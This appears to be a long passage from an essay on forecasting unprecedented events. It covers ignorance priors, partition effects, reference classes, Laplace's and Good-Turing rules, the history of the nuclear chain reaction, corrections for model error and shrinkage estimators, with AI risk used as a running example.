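He supports this with a story about a code book. Someone is about to receive a number that stands for one of 16 messages about two matters, "land" and "sea". The messages include "sea", "not sea" and "land or not sea", and she knows nothing about which are true. She then learns that she has the wrong book, and that in the right one each number stands for the opposite of what she thought, so the number she took to mean "sea" means "not sea". If she is really ignorant, this should not change how strongly she believes the message, so she must believe "sea" and "not sea" equally. Norton adds one modest assumption, that nobody should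 believe a claim less than another claim that implies it. From these he proves that she must believe all 14 messages that could be either true or false equally.

Probabilities cannot all share one value in this way. The value would have to be 50%, because "sea" and "not sea" add up to 100%. "Land and sea" and "land but not sea" would then also have 50% each, which would make "land" 100% instead of 50%. Norton therefore uses a single value that is not a number, which he calls I and places somewhere between certainty and complete disbelief.

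This avoids the puzzles about cubes, countries and wine, and it distinguishes two cases that a probability alone does not. A forecaster might give a scenario a 1% chance because strong evidence counts against it, or only because they listed 99 others beside it. In the second case, the forecaster is still expressing 99% confidence that the scenario will not happen, and the list is weak grounds for that confidence.

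But the value I has little practical use. A forecast of I cannot be given a Brier score, and a town that assigns it to a flood cannot work out whether a barrier is worth the money. Norton's argument undermines the claim that 50% represents total ignorance, but it does not show what forecasters should say when they have partial knowledge, as most do.

### Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know"

Many people already use 50% to mean something closer to Norton's state of ignorance than to an even probability. When surveys ask for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, an oddly large number of people answer 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, compared answers to an open question with answers on a scale that showed the options. In their two studies, the spike at 50 disappeared when people saw the scale. They concluded that the open question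 leads some people to say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues later treated these extra 50s as a problem for anyone who relies on judged probabilities, and looked for a way to redistribute them over the rest of the scale (*What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, 2002). The size of the problem depends on how an analyst combines the answers. If 90 people in a hundred say an event has a 2% chance and the other ten say 50% because they don't know, the average is 6.8%, more than three times the typical answer, but the median is still 2%.

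A follow-up question can show whether a 50% answer is an estimate or means that the person doesn't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. It would be useful to ask the same question about a 50% forecast for an event that has never happened. If the forecaster didn't know the chances, the 50% should carry almost no weight against another person's worked-out 5%.

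### Estimates that drift toward an equal share

Even people who know something about a subject tend to give probabilities that are too close to an even split of whatever list they have in mind. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, divided up events in different ways and asked people for the probabilities. They think a typical person starts by giving every item an equal share and then adjusts too little for what she knows. In five studies, they found this effect both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis showed it too.

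The wording of a question alone can suggest a list of possible outcomes. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked others for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 American adults and found effects in the same direction, though mostly weaker. The table shows the average answers, and its last column gives w, how strongly answers would have to be pulled toward each wording's equal share to produce the gap between the two.

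| Question | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording | Implied pull, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 0.08 |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs among 100 applicants | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0.31 |

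Chance could explain the gaps in the lacrosse and stock averages. The weekday question is a useful check because its longer list raises the equal share, and the answers rose too. The implied pulls are probably too low, since many people ignored the wording. For example, a third of those who saw the two-outcome question about Sunday still answered close to one in seven. But Ding and Feldman found that the wording did not affect people's choices, as about a fifth chose a bet on IBM over a sure $10 under either wording. In 2003, by contrast, the two-outcome wording had raised the share who took a similar bet from 11% to 23%.

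One explanation is that people estimate a probability from a few cases they remember or imagine, then adjust it toward an equal split among the outcomes. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models this process with an estimate much like Laplace's rule. Suppose someone remembers four weeks, and Sunday was the hottest day in one of them. If one imaginary case is added per outcome, she gives Sunday a 33% chance when she considers two outcomes (Sunday or another day) and 18% when she considers seven (one for each day). If she remembers forty weeks and Sunday was hottest in ten, her estimates are 26% and 23%. On this account, how the possibilities are divided matters most for events with the fewest cases to recall or imagine, including unprecedented ones.

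In 2023, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber reported experiments on gambles, belief revision and economic forecasts in which they also measured how sure participants were of their answers. The less sure people were, the less their answers varied with the true probabilities and the more they clustered around an intermediate value. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people were still influenced by how the possibilities were listed, even when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

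Forecasters who move toward 50% out of humility may therefore be making the same adjustment twice. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu describe a judged probability as a weighted mix of a person's real support for the event and an equal share for each item on the list of possibilities, and they aim to reduce the effect of the list. Suppose a forecaster's knowledge supports 4%, but framing the question as yes-or-no has already moved her a quarter of the way to 50%. She then says 15.5%. If she moves another quarter of the way because the event is unprecedented, she reaches about 24%, six times what her knowledge supports. She can check for the first shift by asking herself the question again with several specific alternatives listed. If her answer falls a lot, part of her original figure came from the wording, and she should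 remove that part before deciding whether novelty calls for any further move.

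## The case for falling back on a wider reference class

A forecaster who distrusts her own estimate for an unprecedented event can move it toward a base rate instead of toward 50%, because even an event with no precedent belongs to larger groups of cases. AI has never caused human extinction, but history contains many new technologies and many predictions of catastrophe, and catastrophe very rarely followed.

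Suppose the forecaster starts at 10% and thinks that 2% of comparable warnings come true. Moving halfway to that base rate, to 6%, improves her expected Brier score if such events happen less than 8% of the time. Moving halfway to 50%, to 30%, improves it only if they happen more than 20% of the time. If the true rate is between 8% and 20%, she does better to stay at 10%.

### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to a school textbook he was writing with a group at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reprints his account. He asked everyone to write down separately when they would hand a finished book to the Ministry of Education, and all the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked a curriculum expert in the group how similar teams had done. The expert said that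 about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken roughly seven to ten years, and he rated their own team slightly below average. He had known this when he wrote down his own guess, and Kahneman admits he did not act on the answer.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called the group's original method the inside view, which means forecasting from the plan and its obstacles. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. They argued that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique and so neglect past statistics. If that is right, the feeling that a situation is unprecedented is weak evidence that it is, since people also feel this way about ordinary projects such as writing a textbook.

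Psychologists have found this neglect in simple experiments. Beck describes one from 1973, in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from a group with the numbers reversed. People knew the chance that a randomly chosen sketch was an engineer's, but they seemed to ignore the mix once they had read a sketch. The wiki page *Inside/Outside View* reports a study of Christmas shopping in which students who pictured how, where and when they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others, who were only asked for a date, expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before.

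Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, advises people to start from the outside view and then adjust for the details of the case. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommends the method especially for non-routine projects. But in most of this evidence the past cases closely resemble the new one, as last Christmas resembles this one. An unprecedented event has never happened before, so the forecaster has to use a wider class.

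### Laplace's rule

Zero occurrences in a handful of opportunities do not justify a forecast of 0%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a figure instead. It treats each opportunity as a trial with the same unknown chance p of the event, and it assumes that before any trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the chance is p, the probability of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n such trials each value of p gets a weight proportional to that. The forecast for the next trial is the weighted average of p:

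∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp.

The integral before the division sign equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and the one after it equals 1/(n + 1), so the forecast is 1/(n + 2). In an example from *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, someone who has been late to his first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third.

Critics have ridiculed the rule of succession since the nineteenth century because Laplace used it to predict the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history, each with a sunrise, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that critics usually leave out Laplace's next sentence, which says the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates days and seasons. Richard Price, who had published similar calculations before Laplace, warned that they assume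 total ignorance of nature. Both men were describing what the count alone supports, and a person who knows more should use that knowledge too.

The rule also contains a guess that isn't based on history, because it gives a forecast of 1/2 when there have been no trials (n = 0). Zabell calls this the rule's "Achilles's heel". As the textbook chapter notes, the rule would have given George Washington a 50% chance of resigning. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found the same fault while looking for a way to forecast human-level AI. Applied to an ambitious research project with one trial per year, the rule gives a 91% chance of success within ten years of starting. If each trial lasts two years, the figure is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%. So the rule keeps the 50% ignorance prior and that prior's dependence on how someone divides up the possibilities.

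Davidson's repair is to choose the chance on the first trial instead of accepting 50%. Call it 1/X. One way to picture this is to imagine X earlier trials, in exactly one of which the event happened. After n real trials without the event, there is one occurrence in X + n trials, so the forecast is

1/(X + n).

Laplace's rule is the case in which X is 2. (A forecaster can also vary how firmly she holds the starting guess. If she imagines v occurrences in vX trials, the forecast becomes 1/(X + n/v), and a smaller v lets the real record take over sooner.)

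| Trials without the event | X = 2 (Laplace) | X = 100 | X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.91% | 0.099% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0.091% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0099% | 0.0091% |

After 10,000 trials the starting guess hardly matters, but after ten trials the highest forecast is more than 80 times the lowest. An event that has never happened despite many chances is therefore fairly easy to forecast. When the situation itself is new, there have been few trials, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the starting guess.

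The forecaster can take X from a wider class. Suppose a quarter of comparable research problems are solved within 20 years, a figure Davidson makes up for illustration. With yearly trials, the chance of at least one success in the first k years is k/(X + k − 1), so X is 61. The chance of success in the first ten years is then 10/70, or one in seven. With monthly trials, X is 721 and the ten-year chance is still one in seven. Taking X from a record of similar projects removes the problem of choosing a trial length, but the forecaster has to decide which projects are similar.

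### The vote that decides an election

Laplace's rule uses only the fact that the event has not happened, and ignores how close it has come. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, used the closeness of past elections to estimate the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. About fifty elections had taken place, and none had come down to a single vote. Political scientists had mostly relied on theoretical models that in effect treated voters as tossing coins. With 160,000 voters, such a model typically puts the result within about an eighth of a percentage point of an even split, whereas the state-level errors in real forecasts were about three points.

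A vote decides the presidency if it breaks a tie in the voter's state and that state then decides the national result. In a rough version of their estimate, Gelman and colleagues multiplied the chances of these two events. The Democratic share of the vote was between 48% and 52% in 18% of past state results. In a state with 2 million voters, that range covers 80,000 possible vote counts, so the chance of an exact tie is 18% divided by 80,000, or about 1 in 440,000. They based the chance that the state decides the national result on the eleven elections from 1948 to 1988, in two of which switching 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. For a state with 10 electoral votes, they took a fifth of 2/11 and halved it because casting a vote has half the effect of switching one, which gives about 1.8%. Multiplying the two chances gives about 1 in 25 million.

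Their full model, which forecasts each state from polls, the economy and past results, puts the chance that one vote makes a difference at about 1 in 10 million for close elections such as 1992 and 1 in hundreds of millions for landslides. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) later estimated the chance for 2008 in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* They put it at 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most.

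Near misses allow a check on this kind of reasoning. Of 20,597 elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes, 293 by fewer than 500, 49 by fewer than 100 and 6 by fewer than 10. The count is roughly proportional to the margin, at about half an election per vote. So the chance that a single vote decides a House election is about 0.5 in 20,597, or 1 in 41,000.

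Laplace's rule greatly overestimates the chance that a single vote will decide a presidential election. With about fifty elections and no single-vote result, it gives about a 2% chance for the next one. Adding up the state-by-state estimates for a close election gives a chance on the order of 1 in 200,000, thousands of times lower. The rule doesn't account for the millions of other possible margins.

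This approach works best when the event lies within the range of past outcomes, as a tied election does, because candidates regularly win and lose by small margins. To estimate the chance of an epidemic that kills everyone using data on smaller epidemics, a forecaster has to assume that the pattern continues far beyond the worst one on record. Gelman and colleagues trusted their exact figures less for landslide years, when a tie was far from the expected result.

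### Meeting a new kind of thing

Sometimes nobody has thought of the event. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1991) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a naturalist in unfamiliar country wants to know the chance that the next animal she sees will belong to a species new to her. She can't use Laplace's method because it requires a complete list of the possible outcomes, which she doesn't have.

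In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one item to the list, for anything not yet seen. If the naturalist knew of t species beforehand and has since observed N animals, the next belongs to a new species with probability 1/(N + t + 1). Zabell reproduces the rule with an urn that holds t balls of different colours and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, or with one of an entirely new colour if they drew the black ball. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, and one of them is black.

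Zabell shows that the rule, though it looks arbitrary, follows from the mathematician John Kingman's work in the 1970s on random ways of sorting things into groups that aren't known in advance. The black ball can also count for more or less than one ball. If its weight is θ, the chance of something new is θ/(N + t + θ). This weight plays the same role as X, and the naturalist again needs some basis for choosing it. If she knew of 5 species and has observed 100 animals, a weight of 1 gives a 0.9% chance of a new species, and a weight of 10 gives 8.7%.

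De Morgan's rule gives the same answer whether her 100 animals belonged to three species or to sixty. Alan Turing realised during the Second World War that this discards useful evidence. His assistant I. J. Good developed the idea and published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a sample of 1,000 birds includes ten species that appear only once, the chance is about 1%. This is because a bird picked at random from the sample has a 1% chance of belonging to one of those ten species, and only then is its species missing from the other 999.

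The linguist Geoffrey Sampson contrasts this with the common method of adding 1 to every tally, as Laplace's rule does. In his example, a sample of 1,000 birds contains no nightingales, and adding 1 to each of 30 species' tallies gives nightingales a chance of 1 in 1,030. He calls the method "rotten" because the answer depends on how many species are on the list and is often far from the true frequency.

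A forecaster could apply the Good–Turing estimate to history. Suppose a historian lists 40 major shocks of the past century, 12 of which were the only one of their kind. The estimate then gives about a 30% chance that the next shock will be of a new kind. That 30% is shared among all new kinds, so if the historian can name 60 plausible ones, they average at most 0.5% each. Even if unprecedented shocks happen often, that is therefore no reason to expect the particular one under discussion.

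The 30% also depends on how the historian sorts the shocks, because kinds of historical event lack the fairly clear boundaries that bird species have. If she describes the shocks in enough detail, each of the 40 is the only one of its kind and the estimate rises to 100%.

### Reference class tennis

The main objection to falling back on a wider class is that rival classes can give opposite answers, which is known as the reference class problem. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should forecast the long-term future by looking at similar cases rather than by picturing how things will go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits its own conclusion.

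Scott Alexander's two records for AI lead to very different probabilities under Laplace's rule, which adds one occurrence and two trials to any record. For the hundred inventions, none of them fatal, the rule gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. For the dozen older species, all of which disappeared, it gives 13 in 14, or about 93%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so it doesn't help in choosing between the records.

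Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, found the same difficulty in ordinary forecasting questions. To estimate the chance that the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, then 37, would stay alive, a forecaster could start from the life expectancy of North Korean men, which was 68, or from the ages at which his brother (46), father (70) and grandfather (82) died. The most relevant class seems to be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member.

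A reader of Manheim's post described a dispute on the forecasting site Metaculus over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, would still be alive at the start of 2021. One forecaster started from the 0.3% death rate for American women her age and objected that a 10% chance of death, 33 times that rate, was implausibly high. The reader thought the death rate was a poor place to start because most of what was special about her case had nothing to do with natural death.

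Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from one another. Otherwise, he says, the forecaster is making an analogy, which deserves less trust than a base rate. This test is sensible, and most of the outside view's successes pass it. But it also rules out many of the wide classes proposed for unprecedented events, and it leaves open what to use instead.

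### Choosing and combining classes

The 2016 forecast that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance shows how a careless choice of reference class can distort a forecast. No candidate who "could never be president" had ever won, so the writer started from a base rate of 0%, then raised it to 3% because Trump was polling well. But that class excludes winners by definition, so the 0% came from the definition rather than from history.

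Even if the reference class had been sound, its record of zero wins would also have been weak evidence. If it had contained five earlier candidates, none of whom won, Laplace's rule would have given the sixth a 14% chance before accounting for the polls. When Trump won, a 3% forecast received a log penalty of 3.5, while a 14% forecast would have received 1.9.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends using the simplest classes available and adjusting only for obviously important, objective factors such as age. Anyone can check whether someone is a sitting president or a 78-year-old man, whatever they think of the forecast, so simple classes leave the forecaster less room to choose the answer she wants.

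Simple, objective reference classes can still be the wrong ones. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident involving the Black historian John Hope Franklin. At his Washington club, where most of the attendants and few of the members were Black, a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Race was a simple, objective way to sort the people in the room. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so clothing would have given her the right answer. In 1876, the philosopher John Venn described the general difficulty of choosing a class. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases to count.

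The other common remedy is to average several classes. Kahneman advised looking up the statistics for more than one class, trusting the result if they roughly agree, and thinking harder if they don't. Davidson lists several classes, estimates X from each, and weights the estimates by how relevant he thinks each class is.

The record can then correct some of those weights. Suppose one class suggests an X of 10 and another an X of 1,000, the forecaster trusts them equally, and the event then fails to happen in 50 trials. The chance of that was about 15% if X is 10, but 95% if X is 1,000. Bayes's theorem multiplies each weight by the corresponding chance and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which leaves 14% of the weight on the class with an X of 10 and 86% on the other. The forecast for the next trial falls to 0.3%, instead of the 0.9% that equal weights would give. This is a good answer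 to reference class tennis where a long run of trials exists, because a class that made the event look likely loses weight each time the event fails to happen.

In a new situation with no trials, forecasters have to choose the weights by judgment alone, and their choice greatly affects the forecast. Equal weights on Alexander's two records give a 47% chance of extinction, close to the 50% that wider classes were supposed to replace. Putting 90% of the weight on inventions gives 10%. Getting below 2% requires putting about 99% of the weight on inventions, and a forecaster who is that sure which comparison is right can hardly call the situation baffling.

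Averaging also leaves open who chooses the classes. Another reader of Manheim's post pointed out that the number of possible classes grows exponentially with the number of items, so even ten stocks can be grouped in about a thousand ways. People think of the classes their own experience has made familiar, and he suggested widening the forecast to allow for that.

Manheim doubts that better weights are the answer. One of his questions was what Tesla's stock price would be in six months. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but it was $1,800 when he wrote, so past prices were a bad guide. Few stocks had risen ninefold in a year, and those were unlike Tesla. He instead used option prices, which reflect how far traders expect a stock to move. He says this had given him much better Brier scores in earlier tournaments than forecasters who built their own models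 from past prices. If a stock moves roughly at random from its current price, the size of its past movements is useful for forecasting, but its past prices are not. Manheim needed that model of how prices behave to know which past cases to count.

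## The case for relying on causes and trends, with an allowance for error

Manheim could tell which past stock prices to count only because he had a model of how prices move. Some forecasters conclude that they should use this kind of knowledge directly. An event that has never happened still has causes, and people may have measured those causes many times. If a quantity has grown at a steady rate for years, a forecaster can also estimate when it will pass a level it has never reached, as people now do with AI benchmarks. But such a trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it, so she needs a reason to expect the driver to continue.

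### The chain reaction before 1942

Physicists argued about the nuclear chain reaction for nine years before anyone produced one. In a chain reaction, neutrons (uncharged particles from atomic nuclei) split other nuclei, which release more neutrons that split more nuclei.

The idea came from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls reading in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called large-scale atomic power "moonshine". While crossing a London street, Szilard realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going, if there was enough of it. He didn't know of any such element, and his first candidate, beryllium, seemed heavy enough to break apart only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise the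 £2,000. Later he suspected indium, but his own experiments ruled it out. On 21 December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the process because he couldn't make it work.

A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he immediately expected the fragments to emit neutrons, because heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. The common form of uranium has 92 protons and 146 neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the fragments start with about 14 neutrons too many, because the heaviest stable forms of those elements hold only 132 between them.

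Szilard wanted to keep this secret from Germany, and asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to put the case to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard mentions no calculation behind the figure, and Fermi seems to have produced it on the spot to explain what he meant by "remote".

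Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that Fermi had no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction as low as 10%. He says existing physics pointed toward a chain reaction, and that finding one impossible would have meant discovering a new physical fact. His argument is good for the release of neutrons but weaker for a chain reaction, because nobody knew how many neutrons would come out or how many the uranium would absorb without splitting. Ordinary uranium in ordinary water turned out not to sustain a reaction, and Szilard had just spent five years on elements that failed. An estimate well above 10% was defensible, but the physics known in January 1939 did not require one close to 100%.

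Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, settled the first question in March with a rented gram of radium. Once they had the equipment, they saw the neutrons in one afternoon.

Raising Fermi's forecast from 10% to 50% would have cut his log penalty from 2.30 to 0.69, but the same rule would have done badly on Szilard's other candidates. If a forecaster in 1934 had given each of the 92 elements a 50% chance of sustaining a chain reaction, her average Brier score would have been 0.25. Giving each element 1% would have produced a better score, about 0.011, because uranium is the only one with which anyone has managed it.

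By December 1942 Fermi's team had built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite and measured how far each fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. On 2 December, at the University of Chicago, Fermi announced in advance which movement of a control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (If Anyone Builds It), the radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times. Laplace's rule, applied to thirty earlier piles that had all failed to sustain a reaction, would have given this one a 3% chance of doing so.

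### Why the reassuring forecasts failed

The physicists who dismissed atomic power also reasoned from causes. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects their arguments. In the particle accelerators of the 1930s, only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so the machines used far more energy than the reactions released. Robert Millikan pointed out that elements able to release energy by breaking apart account for less than 1% of matter, though 1% of the Earth's minable crust is still a large amount. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that atomic power seemed to get further away as physicists learned more.

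These arguments were largely right about the methods of the time, but they failed because they treated future methods as improved versions of existing ones. Nobody expected a nucleus to break into large pieces, even though the known masses of the elements showed that splitting a heavy one would release energy. The Russian physicist Lev Landau came close in 1934, when he said that everything would be solved if someone found a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them.

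Another reassuring argument was based on the age of the Earth. Rutherford told a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago. Otto Frisch, who helped explain fission, at first reasoned that uranium must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction, since uranium deposits still exist. But more than 99% of natural uranium is a form that absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and other material in the ore absorbs them too. People can purify the uranium and surround it with graphite, which slows the neutrons so that they split more of the uranium.

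In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that made a similar mistake. A French team had tested uranium under water, and the reaction had died out. The team warned that this might be true only of their own set-up, but the article reassured readers that most scientists thought it was true in general. Sandberg replies that evidence from one set of conditions does not reliably carry over to others if people can change the conditions. Szilard drew the opposite conclusion from the French team's work. He thought uranium in water had come so close to a chain reaction that using graphite instead of water should be enough to produce one. Fermi told Szilard that he did not think much of the French paper.

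Bohr made a subtler error in April 1939. He judged a bomb impossible because separating enough of the rare form of uranium "would take the entire efforts of a country". A year later, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, rather than the tons estimated earlier. The work still cost the United States two billion dollars. Bohr correctly expected that it would take an enormous effort, but he assumed that no country would make one.

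### Allowing for a faulty model

All these forecasts were conditional on assumptions, and the forecasters left out the chance that an assumption was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the correction. If a model gives an event probability p, then

P = P(model sound) × p + P(model unsound) × r

where r, the fallback, is the probability of the event if the model is unsound. This is the formula for the pull toward ignorance with different labels. The strength w is the chance that the model is unsound, and r takes the place of u.

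Suppose a model gives an event a 0.1% probability and is 90% likely to be sound. If the forecaster would fall back on 50% were the model unsound, the overall forecast is 0.09% + 5%, or about 5.1%. With a fallback of 1%, it is 0.09% + 0.1%, or 0.19%. The first forecast is about 27 times the second, even though the forecaster has the same doubts about the model in both cases.

| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback 1% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% |
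|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 5.1% | 25% |

Someone who moves a forecast to 5% because "the model could be wrong" also has to explain why the event would have a 50% chance of happening if the model were wrong.

Allowing for error matters most when the estimated probability is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the estimate rises to about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, then the most powerful particle accelerator, would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough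 to support such a figure. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and disaster had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening if it was, the probability would be about 10⁻¹².

Flaws in scientific work are common enough to take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. One safety argument for an earlier collider took about 30 steps to show that the yearly risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

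Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in that argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only have observed a planet that survived. The repaired argument put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than before. This is only one case, but it shows that finding a flaw in an argument that an event is unlikely need not make the event likely.

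### Choosing the fallback

Ord and colleagues admit that the fallback is the hardest term to estimate. They calculate that if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial argument. A figure of 10% or 50% also needs an argument.

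A forecaster who suspects her model is flawed can start by asking what kind of flaw it might have. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation, in the model and in the theory behind it. A calculation error may leave the answer roughly right, while a false theory may invalidate most of it. Suppose her model gives a probability of 0.1%, and she sees a 5% chance of a calculation error, a 4% chance of a bad modelling assumption and a 1% chance of a false theory. If her estimates in those three cases would be 1%, 5% and 20%, her overall forecast is 0.54%. More than four fifths of that comes from the possible errors, and she can defend or revise her figures for each one separately.

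A forecaster can also look at similar events. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, suggests a rule for judging decisions when something may happen that nobody listed. The decision maker ranks the most important features, finds the foreseen events that share as many of the top features as possible, and uses the average result of her decision across those events. Bordley applies this to how good or bad the results would be rather than to how probable they are, but the same matching could supply a fallback probability, the base rate for the nearest known class. Choosing a reference class would still be difficult, but the choice would affect only the part of the forecast that depends on the model being wrong.

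Sometimes it is easier to make the fallback matter less by finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time, and even a 50% fallback then gives an overall probability of just 0.6%. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did something like this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If black holes did not evaporate, they would also be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged ones from natural collisions would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, black holes would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

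### Shrinking noisy estimates

Statisticians have a separate reason for moving estimates. In 1956 Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once from noisy measurements, taking each measurement at face value is not the best method. In 1961 he and Willard James gave a better one. For k measurements x₁, x₂ and so on, each with error variance σ², it moves every measurement toward a chosen target m:

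new estimate = m + (1 − (k − 2)σ²/S)(x − m)

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected total squared error is lower than with the raw measurements, whatever the true values are.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the method famous with baseball. They took 18 players' batting averages from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and moved each one most of the way toward the group's average. Roberto Clemente had hit .400, which probably reflected both skill and luck. The method lowered his estimate to .294, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Across all 18 players, the adjusted estimates had less than a third of the total squared error of the raw averages.

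The gain depends on how close the target is to the true values. With ten quantities and an error variance of 1, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 10. The method reduces this to 2 if every true value equals the target, and to almost exactly 10 if the true values are far from it. A bad target doesn't increase the expected error because it makes S large, and a large S makes the move small.

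A forecaster with one unprecedented event has no such protection, because she chooses the strength of the pull herself. Empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the typical value and its spread from many similar cases, show what she would need to know. If the true values vary around their average with variance τ², the best weight on that average is

w = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

Suppose her estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, and the true chances of similar events vary by about 5 points around an average of 20%. The best w is then one half. Moving her estimates halfway to 20% reduces her typical error from 5 points to about 3.5, while moving them halfway to 50% raises it to about 15. If she moved toward 50% instead, the best w would be less than 3%.

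Novelty can make an estimate noisier, which raises σ² and w, so people often argue that it calls for a stronger pull. But a new kind of event may also be less like the earlier cases, which raises τ² and lowers w. If novelty triples both σ² and τ², w stays the same. A forecaster who says "nothing like this has happened before" has therefore given a reason to distrust both her model and the average she would move toward.

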